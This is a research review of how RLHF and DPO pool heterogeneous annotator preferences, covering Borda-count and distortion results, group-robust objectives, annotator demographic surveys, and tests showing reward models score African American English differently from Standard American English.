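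Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average win rate, or Borda count, is 70%. B therefore gets the highest reward even though most annotators would choose A. The Borda count favors answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable, which can protect a minority. But if C were not among the options, A would win, so the winner depends on which answers the developers include. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the Borda count result to DPO, where an answer's rise in probability during training follows its Borda count against the other answers sampled for that prompt.

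The Borda count reflects how often people prefer an answer, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If the information makes answers one point less useful to 80% of students and twenty points more useful to the other 20%, including it raises average usefulness by 3.2 points, but answers that include it lose four out of five comparisons.

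Pooling does less harm when the hidden differences between annotators add the same kind of random variation to every answer. The pooled reward then usually ranks answers by average usefulness. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because one answer matters far more to one group. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average usefulness from anonymous comparisons, however many it has.

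### How much usefulness pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put limits on this loss. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average usefulness any model could achieve to the average usefulness the method achieves, with both models under the same limit on how far they can move from the starting model. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half of the benefit they could have had.

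In their model, each user gives every answer a utility between 0 and 1, and chooses between two answers by an individual Bradley-Terry formula. The probability of choosing $a$ over $b$ is $\sigma(\gamma(u(a)-u(b)))$, where $\gamma$ sets how reliably people choose the answer that is better for them. If each user gives one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

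$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\gamma}}{1-e^{-\gamma}}$$

which is about 2.5 when $\gamma$ is 5.

A numerical version of their proof shows where the loss comes from. About 20% of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from the others. The other 80% get 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. With $\gamma$ at 5, the first group chooses the special answer 99% of the time, and the second group rejects it 62% of the time. Every comparison therefore comes out 50–50 overall, and no method can tell from the comparisons which answer is special. Yet the special answer has an average utility of 0.2, against 0.08 for each of the others. The loss arises because the logistic curve flattens out, so a preference ten times as strong has only about four times the effect on the comparisons.

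Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. RLHF and DPO do worse, and their distortion can grow exponentially with $\gamma$ under a limit on departure from the starting model. The proof of exponential growth relies on annotators comparing a very different mix of answers from what the starting model produces. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reexamined the result in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* for a version of RLHF that cuts off extreme rewards. They found that distortion grows only in proportion to $\gamma$ if both answers in each pair come from the starting model, according to the summary by Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. The exponential result therefore matters more for developers who reuse answers from other models than for those who have annotators compare their own model's output.

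Distortion is an average over all users, so a model with low distortion can still serve one group badly. Brodkey and colleagues tested this with ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people, which they turned into one simulated comparison per person. Two methods that learned a single policy for everyone made the population better off than choosing coffees at random, but made several subgroups worse off. The researchers also calculated distortion for each group, and for the worst-served group it was 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.12 under random choice.

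### When dialect or language reveals the group

The reward model takes the prompt as input, and a prompt in AAE or Bengali can indicate the user's group. In the worked example, suppose the smaller group wrote its prompts in AAE, the larger group wrote its prompts in SAE, and each group judged the responses to its own prompts. The reward difference could then be −2.20 for one set of prompts and 1.39 for the other, and the trained model could give each group the answer it prefers.

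This depends on having enough judgments for each group. In Brodkey and colleagues' method for visible groups, the main term in the error bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt{Tp}$, where $T$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the group's share of them. A group that supplies 1% of the comparisons has an error bound about ten times as large as it would if it supplied all of them. A reward model also generalizes between similar prompts. If it was trained on very few AAE prompts, it will probably score answers to them much as it scores answers to SAE prompts, applying the larger group's preferences to both.

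More data will not help if the judgments are prejudiced. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an annotator's dislike of the prompt's dialect cancels out if it lowers their opinion of both answers equally. But prejudice can still affect which answer they choose. Annotators may mark down an answer for being in AAE, or think a simpler answer is good enough for a user who writes in AAE. The reward model would learn this as a real preference, and more judgments from the same people would only make its estimate of that preference more precise. A prompt's dialect also doesn't indicate who judged the answers, and those annotators may not speak AAE.

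Using the groups' own judgments, when they are available, can help a great deal. In the coffee study, Brodkey and colleagues gave their method each person's membership in overlapping groups, such as those based on age, gender and coffee expertise, and distortion for the worst-served group fell to 1.08. Their theory predicts the largest gains when members of a group share a favorite answer. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst-case guarantee is no better than with a single policy for everyone.

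### Max-min and group-robust objectives

Another response is to train for the worst-served group instead of the average. MaxMin-RLHF does this in two stages. It first clusters annotators by assigning each one to whichever of several reward models best predicts their choices, retraining each reward model on its cluster, and repeating. It then trains the language model, updating it at each step to raise the reward of the cluster whose reward is currently lowest.

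Compared with training on a single reward, this raised the win rate against the untuned model from 52% to 60% for one of two equal groups of simulated annotators, and from 56% to 57.5% for the other. The effects were similar but smaller for two other pairs of groups. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the test had only 50 prompts, so differences of this size are uncertain.

The max-min step also requires developers to decide how to put different groups' rewards on a common scale. Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards within a group, but which group counts as worst off depends on the overall level of each group's rewards.

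Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid this problem by comparing training losses. They adapt DPO to minimize the largest loss of any group:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{g}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, \mathcal{D}_g)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the data from group $g$. During training, groups with higher losses get more weight. If the prompt hid the group, this objective would produce a stalemate in the worked example. The two groups' losses are equal at a predicted rate of 50%, so the model would stay as it started. Ramesh and colleagues instead add a group label to the prompt, which lets the model answer each group differently.

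They tested a close variant of this method on Gemma-2B, a small open model, with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced the loss for the worst-served country and made losses more equal across countries. However, they treated each country's most popular answer as the preferred one, so minority opinions within a country did not count.

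Focusing on the largest loss can also direct effort to the wrong group. If the members of one group are split 50–50 on every pair, its loss can never fall below 0.69. A second group whose members all agree could reach a loss near zero, but the objective gains nothing from lowering that group's loss once it is below 0.69. Brodkey and colleagues therefore compare each group's result with the best result possible for that group. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method may lower average performance and offers little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn.

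All these methods require someone to choose the groups. Ramesh and colleagues need a group label for every judgment. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups themselves after looking at part of the data, and their guarantee covers only the groups on the list. Clustering avoids demographic labels, but developers still have to choose the number of clusters, and a cluster of people who like short answers may not correspond to any dialect or ethnic group. Dividing people more finely also leaves less data for each group, and ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations.

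### Whether real groups disagree enough

These results show what happens if groups disagree, but not how much real annotators do. The 60 raters in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) were computer programs, divided equally into groups that preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. Such a simulation can test how a method handles conflict, but the researchers built the conflict in. Real survey data can have the opposite weakness. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) acknowledges that its survey data may make agreement between groups unusually easy.

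Pooled comparisons cannot show whether groups disagree. The rate of 0.59 in the worked example could also come from a single population in which everyone prefers A with probability 0.59. Kim and colleagues show that populations with different shares of people favoring each answer can produce identical comparison data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reviews work that reaches a similar conclusion about DPO and proposes richer feedback than a choice between two answers.

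Under strong optimization, it matters most whether the groups favor different answers. If the smaller group in the example preferred A with probability 0.6 instead of 0.1, the model would produce A almost every time, which would suit most people in both groups. To find out how often groups defined by race, gender, dialect or country favor different answers, researchers need surveys that record who made each judgment.

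## Surveys of annotators: who gives the feedback and how far groups differ

Most preference datasets leave out who made each judgment. A few newer ones include each annotator's background, and some of these also include many people's judgments of the same answers.

### Who the annotators are

When OpenAI chose InstructGPT's 40 contractors in 2022, it gave some weight to user groups as well as to agreement with its own researchers. According to Coyne, applicants had to flag sensitive speech in test prompts and rate their own ability to recognize speech that is sensitive for different groups. Researchers also scored applicants' written answers to sensitive prompts.

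Anthropic's early RLHF data came from a similarly small group. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report that 115 annotators produced Anthropic's public dataset of 169,352 comparisons. Most of the judgments came from 28 of them, who made at least 3,000 comparisons each on average. Anthropic chose its workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and the public data do not show who made which choice.

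Recruiting a broader group is difficult even for a company that tries. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, gave a data-labeling company demographic targets for annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, but the 3,603 people who took part did not match them. In India, 69% were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed live video calls. Everyone had to know some English because the instructions were in English. In the US, 77% of annotators had completed a degree or other post-secondary course, and the proportion was about the same in a subset of 350 Americans that the researchers balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

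Developers of current commercial models disclose less than this, even about their balance of human and AI feedback. Coyne describes AI feedback as a major new trend and cites early studies in which it matched or beat human feedback on benchmarks. Developers also use written principles for some of what annotators used to do. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The new constitution explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, whereas the earlier version listed standalone principles. Outsiders can read such a document and object to it, which they can't do with a private set of ratings. But a survey of annotators would not cover the few people who write the document.

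### Disagreement about values and safety

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including census-matched samples in the US and the UK. They asked each person to hold six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something that reflected the person's values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. All participants spoke English, and they were more often White, Western and educated than the world's population.

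Before the conversations, participants rated how much various chatbot qualities mattered to them. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with little disagreement. Reflecting the user's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Differences in preference are therefore likely to matter more when people ask about religion or politics than when they ask simple factual questions.

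The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a small Llama model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places among those from Africa. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the preference scores of the top ten models varied so much that no clear favorite emerged. Participants also chose their own topics, so a model could rank lower in a region because people there asked about things it handled badly.

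The researchers also simulated what happens when a small panel chooses a model for everyone. They drew 100 people from one group, picked the model that this panel rated highest on average, and checked how others had rated it. Panels of US men tended to choose models that suited the US sample less well than those chosen by representative panels. Panels of White participants chose slightly better than representative panels for the US sample as a whole but worse for non-White participants, a loss that the overall average would have hidden. No panel could have pleased everyone, because even the most popular model won only about 45% of the time when US participants compared it with three others.

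Safety judgments vary too. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 US raters to answer 16 safety questions about each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They removed 19 raters for careless work, leaving 104: 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings per conversation, too few to compare groups.

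The raters' majority verdict differed from that of Google's in-house safety experts in 34% of the conversations. The experts judged 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority judged them safe, and 4% safe when the majority judged them unsafe. A rater who always sided with the majority would therefore have agreed with the experts on 66% of the conversations, below the 75% agreement that OpenAI looked for in InstructGPT applicants. The tasks differ, but the comparison shows how a screening test can exclude people with ordinary views.

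The DICES groups also differed in how much their own members agreed. On two of three measures, White raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did, and multiracial raters significantly less. Latino raters had the highest agreement on the third. In a majority vote, a group whose members agree can have more influence than an equally large group whose members are divided, because the divided group's votes partly cancel out.

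### Candidate answers that are too alike

Zhang and colleagues ran the largest of these surveys alongside their annotation project. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the same five countries. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests from a set of 60, such as how to get over stage fright, and chose the best of four short answers to each. One was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers selected the other three to represent two opposite values and a balance between them.

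Most of the prompts tested one of two contrasts that political scientists use to describe differences in values around the world. One, between secular-rational and traditional values, concerns religion, family and authority. The other, between self-expression and survival values, sets personal autonomy against economic and physical security. On each contrast, an answer scored 1 if it leaned toward the secular or self-expressive side, 0 if it leaned the other way, and 0.5 if it was balanced. A participant's score was the average score of the answers they chose.

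The five countries had very similar distributions. In each, most people scored near the middle of both contrasts, but many fell clearly on each side. Countries differ clearly on these same contrasts in the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as God, abortion and national pride. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their everyday prompts brought out fewer national differences. For requests of this kind, a developer would learn little from someone's country about which answer the person wants.

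The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 leading models. In English, nearly all their answers were secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of the human scores were at least as high as the lowest model scores on both contrasts, so most people preferred a mix of values that none of the models produced by default.

That figure excludes every case in which a participant chose Llama's default answer, which happened 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Random choice among the four answers would give 25%, so many people were evidently content with the kind of answer that models already give. When the researchers included these choices, preferences shifted toward self-expression, though a sizable minority in each country still favored survival values.

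The narrow range of the models' answers also limits which preferences annotators can express. When people write to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss," some would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. Developers usually sample candidate answers from the same model, and if all the samples are secular, a religious annotator can only choose the best secular reply. Both DPO and the reward model learn from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, so neither can learn a preference about something the two answers share.

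When Zhang and colleagues sampled a model four times, at least one answer was traditional in only 15% of cases, and at least one was survival-oriented in 30%. The figures rose to 60% and 53% when they asked the model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values", without naming any values.

To see how this affects training, they had GPT-4o play an annotator who always chose the answer closest to one value. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on those choices with SFT followed by DPO, using prompts from PRISM and three sources of candidate answers. The table shows how often the trained model's answers expressed the value more strongly than the original model's. A score of 50% means training had no effect.

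| Value the simulated annotator preferred | One model, sampled four times | Original PRISM answers, from 21 models | One model, asked for diverse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

A simulated annotator who chose the more traditional answer every time had no effect on the model when the candidates came from repeated sampling. Drawing them from 21 different models helped only a little, because the models resemble one another. Real people's preferences are weaker and less consistent than the simulated annotator's, but the experiment still shows that a perfectly representative group of annotators would not be enough if they had the wrong answers to choose from. Likewise, if every candidate answer is in SAE, AAE speakers cannot show whether they would prefer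 one in AAE.

### How much demographics explain

Average differences between demographic groups are often small. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) used people's ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated the comments 0.052 above the overall average and White annotators 0.018 below it, a gap of a little over a quarter of one step on the five-point scale the annotators used. Men and women gave almost identical ratings on average.

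Occhipinti and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Orlikowski and colleagues and by Sorensen and colleagues, in which an annotator's past ratings or stated values predicted their ratings better than demographic labels did. PRISM provides similar evidence. People disagreed about answers to nearly identical questions, and Kirk and colleagues found that most clusters of similar questions came from a demographically mixed set of participants. Demographics predicted the topics people raised somewhat better than chance, but raising a topic is different from rating an answer.

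This limits what a recruitment quota can do. Suppose a developer raised the share of Black annotators from 10% to 20% and cut the share of White annotators by the same amount. With the averages above, the overall offensiveness rating would rise by 0.1 × 0.07, or 0.007 on the scale from 0 to 1, which would change few decisions.

Consistent differences between groups can still matter when they explain a small share of the variation, because they remain after random differences between individuals average out. In an invented example, two equally large groups have average ratings 5 points apart on a 100-point scale, and individuals within each group vary with a standard deviation of 25. Group membership explains only about 1% of the variation between people. But with 1,000 annotators in each group, the 5-point difference would be more than four times its standard error. A reward model trained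 on enough such data could learn the difference, and strong optimization could then magnify it.

Averages over many texts can also hide large differences on a few of them. Black and White annotators might agree about most Reddit comments but disagree sharply about those that discuss race or use AAE. Aroyo and colleagues cite a study by Goyal and colleagues in which African American and LGBTQ raters gave significantly different toxicity ratings from raters in neither group.

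Racial quotas may also miss the annotators who matter most for a particular gap. PRISM, DICES and Zhang's annotation project all recorded ethnicity, but none lists a demographic question about whether American annotators speak AAE. Many Black Americans do not speak it, or do so only in some settings. A developer who wants to know whether answers to AAE prompts are clear and respectful would do better to recruit AAE speakers for that task than to adjust the racial balance of the whole workforce.

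### Ratings that are not settled preferences

Some ratings may not express anyone's preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answer questions they have no opinion about, or make up an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They argue that developers should check whether ratings are stable before deciding how to combine them.

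They looked for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 such pairs, or 20%. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the figure was 36%. But the PluriHarms prompts were less alike, and in four of the seven pairs the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. The other three pairs had equivalent meanings, so they are a fairer test. For those, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

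The researchers then examined 44 cases from PRISM in which the prompt, the answer and the model were identical and the scores still differed by at least 15 points. They sorted them by probable cause:

| Probable cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
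| Mistake or confusion about the task | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement with a statement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 |

These categories are the researchers' interpretations. PRISM participants scored several answers side by side, so a person might give the same greeting a lower score when a better one appeared next to it. That would be reasonable and would not mean the person had no opinion.

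In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, so inconsistency did more than add random noise. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. A developer's rule for discarding unreliable workers can therefore change what a model learns to refuse.

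It is less clear that the consistent annotators are right. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 will look consistent because their scores have little room to differ, so part of the 13-point difference may come from how people use the scale. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close votes. The researchers leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. Filtering annotators by consistency is therefore unlikely to exclude one ethnic group wholesale, although the study could not rule out small effects. Consistency checks also miss differences in how groups interpret a question, which could easily be mistaken for differences in values. If members of one group take "helpful" to mean informative and members of another take it to mean emotionally supportive,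 both can answer consistently. A clearer question would fix this, while training a separate reward for each group would preserve the misunderstanding.

### Extending judgment, giving evidence or holding authority

Whether to set quotas or remove inconsistent annotators depends on the annotators' role. Coyne makes different recommendations for each of the roles introduced earlier, and splits the evidence role in two.

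| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check the work | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | Agreement with the designers | Usually as noise |
| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement with one another | Usually as noise |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Without agreement tests | As information to keep |
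| Decide with authority | A random, representative sample | Without agreement tests | By a fair rule, such as a majority vote |

Coyne argues that if annotators only extend the designers' judgment, we should expect them to resemble the designers, and any objection should be to the designers' own choices rather than to how unrepresentative the annotators are. One reason to accept this arrangement for some decisions is that a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. Another is that the company is easier to hold responsible when it has not handed its decisions to a crowd.

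A company cannot coherently give annotators authority while screening them for agreement with the company, because their authority depends on their independence. Coyne warns that a company could advertise a representative panel while keeping control through its instructions and selection tests. The public might then hold the panel partly responsible for harmful answers that the company had largely determined.

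Coyne proposes collecting judgments about different qualities separately. Designers could decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, and people with medical knowledge could judge whether a dose is correct. A community sample would be the best guide to whether a phrase is offensive, and a representative panel could decide how the model handles political controversies. Separating the judgments would also clarify when to remove inconsistent annotators. It is reasonable to discount their evidence on factual questions, but inconsistency is a weak reason to exclude a citizen from a panel whose authority comes from including everyone.

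When annotators give evidence about harm, Coyne considers a wide range of experience more important than matching the population's proportions, because people who would suffer the harm may notice things that others miss. A small representative panel might include only one or two speakers of a minority dialect, too few to show which problems are common among such speakers.

### AI judges with a demographic profile

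If recruiting annotators is slow and expensive, a developer might instead ask a language model to judge answers as a member of a particular group would. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this on 23 open models from five families, of which 11 were base models and 12 were instruction-tuned (fine-tuned to follow instructions). The models rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of work emails and the intimacy of tweets on five-point scales. The human ratings came from 971 people whose gender, age, race and education were known.

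The researchers compared whole distributions of ratings, because averages can hide disagreement. In one of their examples, four men and four women rated the same comment. Two men chose the second-lowest rating and two the middle one. Two women chose the lowest, one the middle and one the highest. The average is the same for both groups, although the women were far more divided. The similarity score for two distributions $p$ and $q$ over five ratings is

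$$s(p,q) = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left|\,P_k - Q_k\right|$$

where $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the shares of ratings at or below step $k$. Identical distributions score 1, and distributions concentrated at opposite ends of the scale score 0. For the men and women in the example, the four differences are 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, which gives a score of 0.75.

Without a profile, the models generally matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones, and college-educated annotators better than those with less education. The average score gap between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. Fine-tuning seems to have narrowed this gap, though the comparison does not separate SFT from preference fine-tuning. The sizes of the gaps are also uncertain, because they shrank when the researchers matched the number of annotators per group.

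Adding a profile, such as "Black" or "woman", brought 10 of the 11 base models closer to the named group. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it improved the match for five, worsened it for five and made no difference for two, with an average effect near zero. Larger models matched people better overall but did not benefit more from the profiles than smaller ones.

The average for the instruction-tuned models combines opposite effects. Profiles brought the models slightly closer to White annotators and to men, but moved them away from Black and Asian annotators and from women. The similarity score fell most for offensiveness, by 0.074 for Black annotators and 0.087 for Black women. Each comment had only a handful of ratings, so the estimate of how any one group rated a given comment is rough. However, the researchers averaged over many comments and found the same pattern with a measure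 less sensitive to this problem.

The models seem to have responded to a stereotype of who takes offense. Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than average, but a Black profile raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the profile "woman" raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators gave lower politeness ratings than average, but the Asian profile raised the models' politeness ratings.

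Even the improvements may have little to do with understanding the groups. Without a profile, the models rated emails as much less polite than people did, and almost any profile raised their ratings. This brought the ratings closer to those of human annotators in general, but only 5 of 11 profiles moved them in the same direction as the named group's difference from the average. A developer who used such a judge in place of Black annotators would train a model on exaggerated ideas of what offends them, and the data would look as if Black annotators had been consulted.

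## Tests of reward models: how they score dialects

A reward model turns annotators' judgments into scores, so it is the most direct place to look for the preferences that training encodes. Researchers can use it to score any answer to any prompt, including an answer in AAE even if no chatbot would write one, and see the number that reinforcement learning would try to raise. Results from a finished chatbot are harder to interpret because they also depend on the starting model, the strength of the penalty and any later training. However, a bias in the scores does not always reach the language model, as with the Starling reward model's low ratings of most countries.

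*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting the models to favor a particular group's views was not enough to fix this. Two other studies tested dialect, and their results partly conflict.

### Accuracy on AAE text

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models. Five were language models trained with DPO, which score an answer by how much that training changed its probability. The researchers started from RewardBench, a public test in which each prompt comes with a chosen answer and a rejected one. A reward model is right if it scores the chosen answer higher. The researchers removed prompts involving computer code, which left 1,843, mostly in SAE. They then used software to convert the prompts and both answers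 to AAE.

All 17 reward models were less accurate after the text was converted from Standard American English (SAE) to African American English (AAE). Their accuracy on the SAE text ranged from 70% to 89%, and it fell by an average of 4 percentage points on the AAE version. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. In one case, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal above the answer "1234" when the prompt was in SAE, but it scored "1234" higher when the prompt was converted to "What my partner iPhone PIN?" A language model trained on such rewards could learn to be less careful when users write in AAE.

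Accuracy here means agreement with the labels on the original SAE text. Some labels came from human annotators, and others from pairing a strong model's answer with a weak model's. The researchers assumed that converting the text to AAE would not change which answer was better, and they did not ask AAE speakers which they preferred. The drop is therefore evidence that reward models apply the same standard less reliably to AAE, but it does not show whether AAE speakers would have chosen differently.

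Mire and colleagues suggest that a shortage of AAE in the training data is part of the cause. They ran a dialect classifier on the public preference datasets used to train 13 of the reward models. The data's average AAE score was between 0.05 and 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### How good the machine-made AAE was

The software applied two sets of rules. The grammar rules came from *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022). These rules drop "are" from "We are better than before", for example, and turn "He doesn't have a camera" into "He don't have no camera". Three AAE speakers judged each of 2,556 converted sentences. For every rule, a majority accepted the result at least 91.4% of the time. All three speakers accepted it between 58% and 85% of the time, depending on the rule.

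These figures describe single changes, and a long chatbot answer can contain many. If each change had an independent 95% chance of being acceptable, all ten changes in an answer would be acceptable only about 60% of the time. Ziems and colleagues also say that their synthetic text has an extremely high concentration of AAE features.

The other rules, from a system called PhonATe, respell words to reflect pronunciation. Linguistics students who speak AAE rated its output on social media posts 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. The results on chatbot answers could be much stranger. PhonATe turned "interpret" into "intuprite" and "euthanize" into "ufenize", and the correct answer to a division problem became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5."

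The wrong answer to that problem was just "22.5", so the software had nothing to change. In four of the eight errors that Mire and colleagues print, a long, garbled correct answer lost to a very short wrong one. Some of the accuracy drop may therefore come from the software garbling the text. The conversion also raised the answers' average AAE score on the dialect classifier only from 0.06 to 0.10, while AAE written by people scored 0.39. However, the classifier was trained on tweets, so it may underrate AAE in the formal style of a chatbot.

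Machine-made text can also understate a problem. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 reasoning problems. They also applied grammar rules like those in *VALUE* to the SAE originals. The rules lowered language models' accuracy, but less than the human rewriting did, even at the highest density. Besides changing grammar, the speakers had replaced whole phrases, such as "encode the answer" with "wrap it up", which the rules did not do. A rule-based test could therefore understate how often models misunderstand AAE while overstating how much they penalize its style.

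### Whether SAE scores higher

Mire and colleagues next compared the scores of matching SAE and AAE texts, regardless of which answer was correct. They used the converted RewardBench answers and a second set of 2,365 human-written pairs. Most of the second set was the tweet collection that Hofmann and colleagues used for matched-guise probing. *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* (2020) introduced the tweet pairs, and crowdworkers wrote the SAE versions.

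The table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations. A positive number means that SAE scored higher.

| | Machine-made AAE | Human-written pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Type of text | Chatbot answers | Mostly tweets |
| Original version | SAE | AAE |
| Reward models that scored SAE higher | 17 | 6 |
| Reward models that scored AAE higher | 0 | 11 (9 significantly) |
| Range of differences | 0.44 to 1.03 | −0.65 to 0.34 |

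The human-written pairs contradict the claim that reward models generally score AAE lower. Most of the 17 models tended to score it higher, and the average difference across all of them was close to zero (−0.07). The evidence supports only the narrower claim that reward models give lower scores to this machine-altered text.

Mire and colleagues attribute the conflict partly to the tweets, which differ from the text that reward models normally score and come without a prompt. The direction of translation may also matter. The original text was SAE in the machine-made set, where SAE scored higher every time, and AAE in the human-written set, where AAE usually scored higher. Reward models may therefore score original text higher than reworded text, whatever the dialect. Separating this effect from dialect would require chatbot prompts and answers that AAE speakers wrote from scratch, along with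 some that they translated in each direction.

Language models used as judges produce a clearer result on the same tweets. Kondapally and colleagues found that three chat models consistently rated the AAE versions as less intelligent, less polite and less articulate. The bias was larger when the models rated both versions side by side, which matters for AI feedback because the judge normally sees two answers together. But rating the traits of a tweet differs from choosing the more helpful answer, and an AI judge would rarely see a candidate answer in AAE.

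### Whether rewards favor replying in the user's dialect

Mire and colleagues paired each prompt in African American English (AAE) with the same answer in AAE and in Standard American English (SAE). All 17 reward models scored the SAE answer higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. When the prompt was in SAE, they favored the SAE answer by 0.39 to 0.96 standard deviations.

A reply full of garbled words deserves a lower score whatever the user's dialect, so the preference for SAE is weak evidence by itself. The change between SAE and AAE prompts is stronger evidence because the replies were the same for both. On average, the preference for SAE replies fell only from 0.62 to 0.57 when the prompt switched to AAE, so the user's dialect made little difference to which dialect the reward models favored.

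*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports a similar tendency in six instruction-tuned language models. Given the first part of a real AAE tweet, all six favored an SAE continuation over the AAE one. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of them preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The AAE was the original and the SAE was a machine translation, so poor-quality AAE cannot explain the result. The researchers tested only finished models and did not check whether preference fine-tuning had caused the tendency.

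Many AAE speakers may want replies in SAE. The Black Americans surveyed in *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) preferred mainstream English by default in formal settings and were more interested in AAE replies in informal ones. Mire and colleagues cite another study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used SAE. A reward that always favored the user's dialect would therefore suit many people badly, but a fixed preference for SAE also fails those who would like AAE in casual conversation.

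### When only the question's dialect changes

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested ten reward models on human-written AAE, using a corrected version of Lin and colleagues' reasoning problems, 1,200 in all. Each model scored the same correct answer twice, once after the SAE version of the question and once after the AAE version. If only meaning affected the score, the two scores would be equal.

Eight of the ten reward models showed a significant difference, with five scoring the answer higher after the SAE question and three after the AAE question. The direction also changed with the task. Averaged over the ten models, coding answers scored 0.43 points higher after SAE questions, while logic and planning answers scored 0.08 and 0.14 points higher after AAE questions. Math showed no significant difference. All these effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

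Elle also scored single tokens as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens that appeared only in the AAE texts, such as "wanna", scored higher on average than tokens that appeared only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate". This test provides little evidence about dialect because the words in the two lists also differ in meaning, and "Calculate" is a poor answer in any dialect.

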